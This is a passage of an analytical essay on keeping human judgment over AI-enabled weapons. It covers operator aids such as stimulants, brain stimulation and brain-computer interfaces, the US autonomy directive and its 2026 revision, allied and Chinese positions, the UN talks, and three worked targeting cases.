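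Designers can make it easier for soldiers to disagree with a label. A plain outline draws the soldier's eye to a figure without marking it as hostile, and a small mark could show whether the information came from a radio, a colleague or a classifier, and how old it is. Anduril's controls already let the wearer quickly clear the graphics and return to a natural view. This is useful at 50 m in daylight, but at 300 m in the dark the soldier may see nothing without the icon and needs a closer look from a drone or a colleague before firing.

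## Drugs, brain stimulation and brain-computer interfaces

Some augmentation acts on the operator's brain instead of on what the operator sees. Air crews have taken stimulants since the Second World War, and trials show that these drugs keep tired people responsive. The evidence for electrical brain stimulation is much weaker. Brain-computer interfaces have helped some paralysed people a great deal, but no armed force is publicly known to have used one to control a weapon in combat.

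### Stimulants

Investigators have named fatigue as the probable cause of 21–24% of major aviation accidents in the past two decades, according to *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*. Military crews cannot always cancel a flight to sleep, because troops on the ground may be relying on them. *Fatigue in Aviation*, a medical review, describes three stimulants that air forces allow as a last resort:

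| Drug | How it works | Time to peak | Half-life | Usual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | Blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that promotes sleepiness | 30–120 minutes | 4–6 hours | 200–300 mg |
| Dextroamphetamine | Raises dopamine activity | 1.5 hours | 10 hours | 10 mg |
| Modafinil | Uncertain, but it alters several of the brain's chemical signals | 2–4 hours | 12–15 hours | 100–200 mg |

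Pilots have used these drugs widely. The review reports that 65% of pilots deployed in the 1991 Gulf War took dextroamphetamine, and that pilots on one US aircraft carrier took modafinil on 386 of 1,154 sorties. It calls dextroamphetamine the American drug of choice for staying awake for very long periods. But according to Enemark's *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, the US Air Force stopped authorising it over worries about judgment and addiction, and chose modafinil instead. The review may rely on older sources.

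In a Dutch air force trial, 32 employees each took caffeine, modafinil and a placebo on separate days, at midnight after a normal working day (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2024, *Comparison of effects of modafinil and caffeine on fatigue-vulnerable and fatigue-resistant aircrew*). Both drugs improved vigilance during the night, and modafinil's effect lasted longer.

A smaller Belgian trial also looked at whether people on modafinil know how well they are doing. Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, kept 11 student pilots awake for a night on modafinil and for another on a placebo. In a ten-minute test, the students pressed a key whenever a signal appeared, about 100 times in all. At 4 a.m. they had an average of 3 lapses on modafinil and 12 on the placebo. (A lapse is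 a reaction slower than half a second.)

On the placebo, students who reacted slowly tended to rate themselves lower, both before and after the test. On modafinil, their ratings had no significant relationship with their reaction times. This fits earlier research that linked the drug to overconfidence, but the students on modafinil may instead have judged themselves accurately. Average reaction times on modafinil stayed between 318 and 338 milliseconds, while on the placebo they rose from 326 to 383, so students on modafinil had much less change to notice. Four students on modafinil and seven on the placebo said at some point that they would be unsafe to fly.

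The best-known dispute over stimulants and judgment concerns dextroamphetamine, which an American F-16 pilot and his flight leader had taken before the pilot bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar in April 2002, killing four. Their lawyers blamed the drug, while the Air Force blamed the pilots. One case can't settle whether the drug impairs judgment, because pilots take stimulants when they are already tired, and tiredness also impairs judgment. *Fatigue in Aviation* lists euphoria, tunnel vision and raised self-confidence among the drug's possible effects, but reports no proven serious problems among operational crews. *Sleep deprivation*, another medical review, adds dependence and hallucinations.

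In targeting, an operator who misses fewer signals has more chances to use a veto. But telling a bus from a tank is much harder than pressing a key when a signal appears. Tired analysts who know they are slow can also hand over to a colleague, while those who feel fine will probably carry on. Armed forces could test this by giving tired analysts either modafinil or a placebo, planting false targets among real ones, and recording how many of the false ones they catch and how confident they are.

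### Electrical brain stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current, usually 1 or 2 milliamperes, through the head from electrodes on the scalp. The current is supposed to make brain cells near an electrode slightly more or less likely to fire.

Falcone, Coffman and colleagues (2012), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Augments Perceptual Sensitivity and 24-Hour Retention in a Complex Threat Detection Task*, trained 37 people to spot hidden threats in pictures. One group received 2 milliamperes of brain stimulation and the other 0.1, which is probably too little to do anything. By the end of training, the first group had more than twice the second group's sensitivity, and it kept its advantage the next day.

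Sensitivity here measures how well someone separates threats from harmless scenes, regardless of how readily they say "threat". A person who flags 69% of threats and 31% of harmless scenes has a sensitivity of about 1. Doubling that to 2 could mean flagging 84% of threats and 16% of harmless scenes.

US Air Force researchers also found that tDCS helped tired people. McIntire, McKinley and colleagues (2014) kept 30 people awake overnight and gave ten of them tDCS, ten caffeine gum and ten neither. In *A Comparison of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation and Caffeine on Vigilance and Cognitive Performance During Extended Wakefulness*, they report that stimulation helped for longer than caffeine.

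If stimulation improved scores by half a standard deviation, a useful amount, an experiment comparing two groups of ten people would detect the improvement less than one time in five. The few experiments that did detect it would, on average, make it look about twice as large as it was. If researchers mostly publish their successes, the published results will make stimulation look much more effective than it is.

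*Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations from Single-Session Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Horvath, Forte and Carter, 2015) pooled results from different laboratories in 59 analyses and found no significant effect in any of them. Critics replied that the review combined experiments that were too different. The review also did not repeat the threat-detection study. Another reason for doubt is that when researchers measured currents in human cadavers, about three-quarters of the current was lost in the skin and skull.

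Stimulation might still prove useful for teaching people to recognise targets. If so, an air force could use it in the classroom, and nobody would need to wear electrodes while deciding whether to attack. The evidence is too limited to justify relying on stimulation either for training or for decisions about attacks.

### Reading the brain's response to a target

When a person sees something they are looking for, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, puts this response at 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image appears, which can be before the person is aware of having seen anything. Electrodes on the scalp can detect the response, so a computer can show pictures faster than anyone could press a button for each and record which ones the brain reacted to.

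DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used this method in its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System. A 120-megapixel camera watched the landscape, and software picked out pictures of anything suspicious. An operator in a cap of electrodes then saw about ten of these pictures a second. DARPA announced in 2012 that the camera and software alone had raised 810 false alarms an hour. With the operator and the cap, that dropped to five, and the system recognised 91% of targets.

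This was a large improvement, but the tests contained 2,304 target events an hour, or one every 1.6 seconds. A real lookout might see only one all night, and may have stopped paying attention by then. DARPA's announcement also included no comparison with an operator who looked at the same pictures more slowly and pressed a button, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from reading the brain and how much from having a person look at the pictures.

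Telling an armed person from an unarmed one is harder. Koecke cites a 2017 US Army study in which people had to respond to figures with guns and not to figures without them. Median error rates ranged from 5% to 12%, depending on the set-up. If few of the people in view were armed, most flags would be false, as with the software that looked for rocket launchers among ordinary vehicles.

Such a system could still be useful for deciding what to look at again. Suppose an analyst has to search 1,000 pieces of a satellite image, of which 20 contain launchers. At three seconds each, this takes 50 minutes. If a computer shows five a second and flags 90% of the launchers and 10% of everything else, the first pass takes 3 minutes 20 seconds and produces 116 flags. Checking those at three seconds each takes about six more minutes. The analyst finishes in about nine minutes instead of 50, but misses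 two launchers. The method adds little risk as long as a person examines every flagged image before anyone attacks.

Brain signals could also help someone stop a weapon. Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, describes early experiments with a signal that the brain produces when a person sees a machine make a mistake. A weapon could pause when it detected this signal in its supervisor, which might save a moment before the supervisor reacted. A false alarm would delay the weapon rather than kill someone, although a delay during a missile attack on a ship could result in the ship's loss.

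### Controlling drones with brain signals

An interface can read brain signals through a cap or through electrodes that a surgeon places in or near the brain. A cap is safer, but the skull weakens and blurs the signals.

Researchers often compare interfaces by how much information they carry. If a person chooses among N equally likely commands and the computer decodes the choice correctly with probability P, with mistakes spread evenly over the other commands, each choice carries

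B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) ÷ (N − 1)]

bits of information. With four commands and 90% accuracy, that is about 1.4 bits. If each choice takes three seconds, the interface carries a little under half a bit a second.

Even a slow interface can steer a drone. *Quadcopter Control in Three-Dimensional Space Using a Noninvasive Motor Imagery-Based Brain–Computer Interface* (LaFleur, Cassady and colleagues, 2013) reports that five people wearing sensor caps flew a small real drone through foam rings by imagining hand movements. The best result was 90.5% of valid targets reached. The test took place in a gym, without wind or enemy fire.

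Implants are much faster. Neuralink, an American company, said in 2024 that its first patient had controlled a computer cursor at 8 bits a second, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Some of the implant's threads had pulled out of the patient's brain in the weeks after surgery, and the company changed its software to recover the lost performance. Willsey, Shah and colleagues (2025) report in *A High-Performance Brain–Computer Interface for Finger Decoding and Quadcopter Game Control in an Individual with Paralysis* that a paralysed man with implants steered a virtual drone through an obstacle course. DARPA said in 2018 that a volunteer with an implant had commanded three simulated aircraft at once.

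For somebody who cannot move their hands, this is a huge gain. But a healthy soldier can already use a mouse, and the decision to approve an attack carries at most one bit, so data rate rarely limits a supervisor. The operator in the earlier example needed 10 seconds for each drone and could manage seven. If an interface saved half a second per drone, the operator could manage only 7.3, because most of those 10 seconds are spent understanding the situation.

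Decoding errors matter more when a brain-computer interface controls a weapon than when it moves a cursor. In a 2024 trial, an implant decoded a paralysed man's attempted speech with 97.5% of the words correct. One wrong word in 40 is a nuisance in conversation but would be alarming in orders to attack. A decoder that runs continuously can also issue a command when the user intended none. If it checks for a "fire" signal once a second and falsely detects one in every 1,000 checks, it will produce an average of 3.6 unintended commands an hour. Designers could also require the operator to press a physical button, but that would take away most of the time saved.

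*Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, says that military use is still at a very early stage and that much of the research remains in a few countries' laboratories. The introduction to Gielas's article says that the United States and China are field-testing brain-computer interfaces, but the article describes no such test. Until someone publishes one, the primer's account is safer to rely on. Consumer products may also offer an easier route. The primer mentions a Meta wristband that controls smart glasses by reading muscle signals at the wrist instead of signals from the brain.

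Some devices only monitor the user. According to Enemark, developers of the Tempest, a planned British, Italian and Japanese fighter, have discussed helmet sensors that detect when the pilot is overwhelmed so that AI can take over. This makes sense for keeping the aircraft in the air, but for weapons it would hand decisions to the machine just when the pilot could no longer supervise it. Gielas suggests passing the decision to a less stressed person instead. A human would then still decide, provided someone else is available and understands the situation.

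### The argument against "cyborg" drone supervision

Under US Air Force plans, up to five armed drones might accompany a crewed fighter. Enemark asks whether the pilot should supervise them through a brain-computer interface, and answers no. His argument runs:

1. AI-enabled drones may act too fast for a pilot with ordinary controls to supervise them.
2. An interface could let the pilot intervene sooner and so spare some civilians.
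3. A captured pilot with an implant might still be able to command a drone, so the enemy might not treat the pilot as a protected prisoner.
4. A pilot who receives the drone's data directly in the brain might no longer distinguish the AI's conclusions from his or her own thoughts, and so could not override them.
5. These harms outweigh the benefit to civilians.
6. Therefore air forces should not supervise drones in this way.

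The claim that pilots may fall behind is plausible, since flying a fighter leaves little attention for anything else. But an air force could also give each pilot fewer drones, or restrict what the drones may attack. Enemark doubts that armed forces would accept limits on the speed of their AI when they want to outpace an enemy. The same pressure would work against his recommendation to keep the drones controllable without augmenting the pilot.

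The promised gain in speed looks small. Enemark's argument for it is that brain activity comes before movement. Skipping the movement might save about a tenth of a second, but the computer needs some of that time to decode the signal. If the pilot takes two seconds to realise that a target is a civilian aircraft, the saving is at most 5%. Enemark says that putting the pilot near the drone, instead of connecting them by satellite, can save far more time, a few seconds. Koecke notes that a consciously operated interface speeds up an attack only to some extent, because the soldier still has to decide.

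Sending information into the brain might save more time, because the pilot would not have to read a screen. However, implants that do this in people have mostly produced simple sensations, such as a touch on the hand or a spot of light, and none can deliver a list of targets.

As Enemark says, the worry about capture applies only to implants. He argues that an enemy who could not jam the implant might be morally permitted to kill the pilot or forcibly remove the device. This goes too far, because the law of war protects captured fighters who commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A prisoner does not lose that protection just by having a hidden radio, and the captors can take the radio away. They could similarly remove the equipment that connects an implant to the aircraft, or keep the pilot in a shielded room. The pilot's own side could also program its drones to ignore the pilot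 after an ejection.

Enemark's point about fear is harder to answer, because captors who have heard of such implants might harm any pilot they suspect of having one, whatever the law says. Armed forces could reduce the danger by making the connection depend on a visible helmet, but frightened captors might not believe that the implant doesn't connect without it.

His worry about moral agency deserves the most attention. People already follow bad advice from a screen, where they can at least see that it came from a machine. Mantellassi and Madziwa also warn that operators may be unable to distinguish machine inputs from their own thoughts. An interface that only sends commands out of the brain doesn't raise this problem. Enemark quotes other researchers who hope that interfaces will instead keep people involved in decisions that would otherwise be too fast for them. Nobody has tested either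 view with a device that sends targeting advice into the brain. If one is ever built, researchers could give some people wrong advice on a screen and others the same advice through the device, then compare how often each group rejected it.

Enemark's conclusion is reasonable for today's technology, but mainly because the benefit is so small. An air force would be asking pilots to accept brain surgery to save perhaps a tenth of a second. If a future interface saved several seconds and left pilots as willing to overrule the AI as before, much of his argument would no longer apply.

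### Whether the soldier is part of the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules. An armed vehicle clearly needs such a review, but it is less clear how the requirement applies to a soldier who controls the vehicle with their brain.

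Koecke argues that the soldier does not become a weapon, because they can still choose to act or stop. But she thinks the soldier becomes part of a weapon system, and therefore a means of warfare as well as a combatant. An enemy could fire a captured rifle but not a captured brain-controlled gun, which needs its operator's brain. The comparison is not entirely convincing, since a rifle with a fingerprint lock also needs its owner, and few people would call the owner part of the rifle. Reviewers could examine the implant, the decoder and the gun together without settling whether the soldier is part of the weapon system.

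Koecke considers two ways to control a machine gun on an uncrewed vehicle. In one, the soldier picks a target and imagines pressing a button. She finds this lawful because the soldier can watch, hesitate and reconsider. In the other, the gun fires as soon as the soldier's brain reacts to a possible target, before the soldier is aware of it. She finds this unlawful in all circumstances. In an example she borrows, a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon to shoot a wolf that is attacking his goats. A soldier's brain might immediately react to him as an enemy.

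Supporters of the faster system could say that testing might show that a soldier's unconscious reactions are almost always right. Koecke replies that the same soldier could do at least as well by deciding consciously, so the legal duty to take constant care of civilians requires the slower method. Her answer to the need for speed, that a ban would slow both sides equally, is less convincing because an enemy might ignore the ban. Even so, it is hard to find a good use for the system. Automatic defences already stop incoming rockets faster than any brain could react, and against people, saving half a second is rarely worth losing the chance to reconsider.

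Koecke accepts that other lawyers might prefer to judge each attack separately instead of forbidding the device. Gielas suggests a narrow ban, modelled on the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, that would cover either implants or the direct control of weapons by brain signals. A ban on direct control would not affect medical uses, and armed forces would lose little because a soldier can approve an attack with a button.

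### Who answers for a command nobody meant to give

Suppose an operator remembers an earlier attack, the decoder mistakes the memory for an order, and the vehicle fires at a family. Gielas lists three possible explanations for such a killing: the user's intention, a broken device or a flaw in the decoder. Mantellassi and Madziwa add that an enemy might feed false signals into the system.

As with any unreliable weapon, the people who approved the device with a known error rate and the commander who chose to use it near civilians are more responsible for the shot than an operator who could not have prevented it.

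Gielas thinks that recordings of a soldier's stress and workload could help investigators decide whether an action was deliberate. The recordings might show that the operator was exhausted, but they would not show intent. If investigators interpreted them with the same decoder, they might repeat the decoder's mistake. A separate physical confirmation would be much better evidence. The recordings would also reveal soldiers' private mental states to commanders, who could use that information for purposes unrelated to the killing.

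### Consent and going back

Soldiers work for people who can give them orders and decide their careers, so agreeing to an enhancement may not be a free choice. For example, the US Air Force's consent form for the stimulant dextroamphetamine said that taking the drug was voluntary, but also that a commander could judge a pilot who refused it unfit to fly a particular mission. That power may be sensible when a pilot is dangerously tired, but it also gives an ambitious pilot a strong reason to agree.

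The pressure would probably be greater with a brain implant, because a unit might build its tactics around people who have one. Mantellassi and Madziwa say it is critical that soldiers give informed consent and are able to refuse, and they want more research on long-term effects and on how people return to an unenhanced state. Armed forces could protect consent by guaranteeing an equivalent post to anyone who refuses and by leaving the decision to doctors outside the chain of command.

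What soldiers agree to also depends on how easily they can undo it. Modafinil leaves the body within about five days, and an electrode cap comes off in a minute. Removing an implant takes another operation, and a soldier who keeps it after leaving the service will need years of maintenance for it. An armed force that offers implants would have to promise to pay for removal and maintenance, even if it later cancels the programme.

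## How much human judgment the rules require

An operator who is alert, sees well and aims accurately may still have very little say over an attack. How much say a person must have depends on the rules an armed force follows, and the same strike can meet one standard and fail another. Most of the debate is about two phrases, the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the stricter "meaningful human control".

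### What the American directive asks for

The main American rule is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, a commander's judgment hours before launch can count.

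The rule does not require a person to approve each engagement. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 directive does not use it either. Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

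The directive is more specific about design and testing. Testers have to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the person performs and which the system performs. They must also show the system's status and give the operator a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

No test can rule out every mistake, so the directive calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. It makes a senior official responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but gives no figures. The Pentagon does not assume that a weapon is safe just because a person operates it. Human Rights Watch noted that the 2023 text repeats an earlier list of possible causes of failure, which includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction.

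### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon, such as the munition that searches an area for any tank of one type, generally needs two approvals, each from three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review.

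The second review takes place before the munition enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition sitting in place of the one for research. The three officials look at test results, training and a full legal review. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the munition quickly if it behaves in an unintended way. If the Army later wants to use the munition against trucks in a city instead of tanks in a desert, it would probably need both reviews again because the targets and surroundings would be so different.

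Four kinds of weapon can skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles, or bases with people in them, against attacks that are very sudden or very large
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

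The two exemptions for defensive weapons cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. A sentry gun that selected people as targets by itself would need senior approval even with an operator watching. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary approval process for new weapons, and their designers must allow for appropriate levels of human judgment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver, but the general rule on human judgment and the separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply. Under a measure summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the secretary would tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons and the expected duration. Congress could then ask questions, although the weapon might already be in use.

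The best argument for a flexible word like "appropriate" is that one fixed requirement would suit few weapons. A rule strict enough for a drone over a town would make a ship's gun useless against missiles, and the looser rule the gun needs would be dangerous over the town. The flexibility also makes it hard to show that a weapon fails the standard. The senior reviews partly make up for this by requiring particular officials to decide whether each weapon passes. But guided bombs, homing missiles and other semi-autonomous weapons do not go through those reviews, and neither does most of the software that recommends targets for them.

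### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, and that deadline passed on 3 September. No updated text appears to be public as of late November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. It published the 2023 directive but did not announce a major April 2026 change to its targeting doctrine.

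The memorandum gives some idea of what the president wanted from the update, which has to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update also has to fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster, adapting commercial products, and keeping the systems reliable and commanders accountable. The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

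The memorandum's nearest requirement is that AI systems be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A ship's gun that a sailor can switch off meets this definition even if nobody approves its shots. The memorandum does not specify whether repairing the software after a wrong strike counts as corrective action. If it does, a weapon that nobody can stop in flight might also meet the definition.

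It is much firmer about suppliers. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to change one significantly without the government's approval. This protects the government's control over its software, but it doesn't ensure that an operator can control a weapon, for example by calling back a drone.

The 2023 text of the directive requires testers to check that AI in a weapon is robust and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it seems not to cover a program that only recommends targets. An update could close that gap, as Bondar and Mande's CSIS paper proposed.

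The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Early in 2026, the department had decided that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. This order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

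### Whether a human is "always in the loop"

The joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg reporters read the version approved in April 2026 and quoted its new chapter on the future in an article carried by NDTV. The chapter describes current systems as "human in the loop" because a person initiates actions, and it predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and the progress of enemies' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any.

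A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The official's statement about the present is consistent with the doctrine, which describes the future. But if AI begins to initiate attacks while a person only monitors them, the statement will no longer be true in the ordinary sense of "in the loop".

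The statement is doubtful even for a ship's gun set to automatic, since nobody acts before each shot. The official might answer that the gun's simple software is not AI, or that the critical decision was to switch the gun to automatic. The second answer is too broad, because it would also mean that a commander who launches a hundred drones to look for tanks has made the critical decision, and that a human is in the loop for every tank they hit.

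The phrase "AI initiates actions" is just as vague. It covers software that sends a drone for a closer look, which few people would object to, and software that starts an attack and leaves a person a few seconds to cancel it. The Pentagon would have to list the decisions it considers critical before anyone could check whether it keeps its promise.

### British, NATO and Chinese positions

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence has said this can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting limits on it beforehand. It has also said Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

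British officials are reportedly considering ending the requirement that humans always choose the targets. This might be a smaller change than it sounds, because a commander who sets limits beforehand may already leave the choice of individual targets to the weapon. The speed of an enemy's weapons is a better argument for exceptions, such as missile defence, than for dropping the requirement in planned strikes.

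NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. They are similar to the five AI principles in the American directive. Both lists call for appropriate judgment and care, and for a way to disengage or switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, but neither requires a person to approve each attack.

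China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Under its very narrow definition, such a weapon must be lethal, work without any human involvement during the whole task, be impossible to stop once started, attack indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed people's expectations. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict armed forces, and a manufacturer could avoid it by including a way to turn the weapon off.

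### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Definitions vary, but they usually include four conditions:

- **Information.** The person knows enough about the target, the surroundings and how the weapon is likely to behave.
- **Time.** The person can think about the decision before making it.
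- **Ability to intervene.** The person can change or stop the attack if something is wrong.
- **Responsibility.** Someone who had real influence over the attack will answer for it.

These conditions are easier to check than whether human judgment was "appropriate". After a bad strike, investigators can ask what the operator's screen showed, how long the operator looked at it, whether anyone could have stopped the weapon, and who had the authority to do so.

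The conditions are still matters of degree. A pilot watching a truck through a drone's camera has some information about it, but may not know who is inside. The conditions can also conflict, since waiting for another image gives a person more information but leaves less time. On a strict reading, an artillery shell fails the third condition as soon as the gunner fires it. Supporters can avoid this result by counting a chance to intervene before launch as enough, as long as the weapon then acts for only a short time and in a small area. Much of the disagreement is about how short that time and how small that area must be.

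A 2026 proposal would replace the phrase with "meaningful human command". Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, had already used that term in 2023 for a scheme based on the instructions patients leave in case they become too ill to decide about their treatment. Before a military operation, a commander would write an "advance control directive" that authorises what a machine may do later, when events are too fast or too slow for a person to follow.

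Command in this sense describes automatic missile defence better than control does, because the captain's real decisions are when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. Work similarly holds that a commander's deliberate decision to attack can be enough. However, unlike patients, who write instructions about their own bodies, a commander writes instructions about other people, who have not agreed to anything. The commander also cannot foresee everything.

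If "command" meant only that somebody gave an order, nearly every attack would meet the standard. For the standard to exclude more attacks, the order would have to specify a place and a type of target, expire after a set time, and require someone to cancel it if conditions change.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

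Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

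The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already caused some formal sessions to be cancelled, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The resulting compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. That number is probably higher than 100 because a state can want an instrument without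 wanting it to be binding.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants much the same rules, including a ban on any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control.

Some observers and former officers think states should be ready to leave the UN framework if it keeps failing. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and got treaties with clear prohibitions. But the United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the UN talks in Geneva produce, but it would probably not bind the countries that make many of these weapons.

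### Three cases

The table applies each standard to three cases, though several of the answers depend on details. In the first, a ship's gun is set to automatic over open sea. In the second, a jammer cuts a drone's radio link just after its pilot has marked a truck, and the drone finishes the attack. In the third, an officer spends ten seconds approving a target that AI software has nominated.

| Standard | Ship's gun on automatic | Jammed drone finishing its attack | Ten-second approval |
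|---|---|---|---|
| American directive | Allowed without senior review | Allowed without senior review if it has no mode for finding its own targets | Allowed, with no minimum time |
| British policy since 2022 | Allowed if the crew sets suitable limits | Probably allowed | Unclear, because it depends on the context |
| NATO principles | Met, since the crew can switch it off | Doubtful, since nobody can switch it off | Met if the officer takes appropriate care |
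| China's proposed ban | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| ICRC proposal | Restricted but not banned | Probably not covered, since the pilot chose the truck | Not covered, since a person chose the target |
| Meaningful human control | Met if the crew knows the area is clear | Met only if the remaining flight is short | Usually not met |
| Meaningful human command | Met if the captain set clear limits | Met if the order covered a lost link | Depends on the limits the commander set |

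The gun meets the rules most easily, but it would meet them less easily near a busy air route. It does not identify what it fires at, so the crew has to know which aircraft are nearby. A crewed aircraft is also equipment, so the American exemption for materiel targets does not by itself protect the people on board.

The American exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode. If the drone is also designed to search for any truck after losing its link, it needs senior approval, even if pilots nearly always mark a target first.

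The directive's rule about breaking off or asking for more input also applies here. A jammed drone cannot contact the pilot, so it has to be able to break off by itself. At 100 km/h it needs about 29 seconds to fly the last 800 m. Its designers could make it abandon the attack after 40 seconds, or if the truck moves more than 200 m from where the pilot marked it. These limits would keep the attack close to what the pilot approved. They would not stop the attack if a bus pulled up beside the truck, so the attack does not meet a strict reading of meaningful human control.

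The officer in the third case is in the loop in the ordinary sense but may have the least real control of the three. At ten seconds per target, one officer could approve 360 targets an hour. Ten seconds might be enough to confirm a warship that several sensors have tracked all day, but it is not enough to check whether a building listed as a barracks has become a school, so the approval usually fails the conditions on information and time.

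A treaty on autonomous weapons might not change this, because autonomous weapons select targets without a person, and here a person selects the target, however briefly. The American directive requires controls that let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", but only for weapon systems. If the officer approves targets in a separate planning program, the requirement may not apply to that program.
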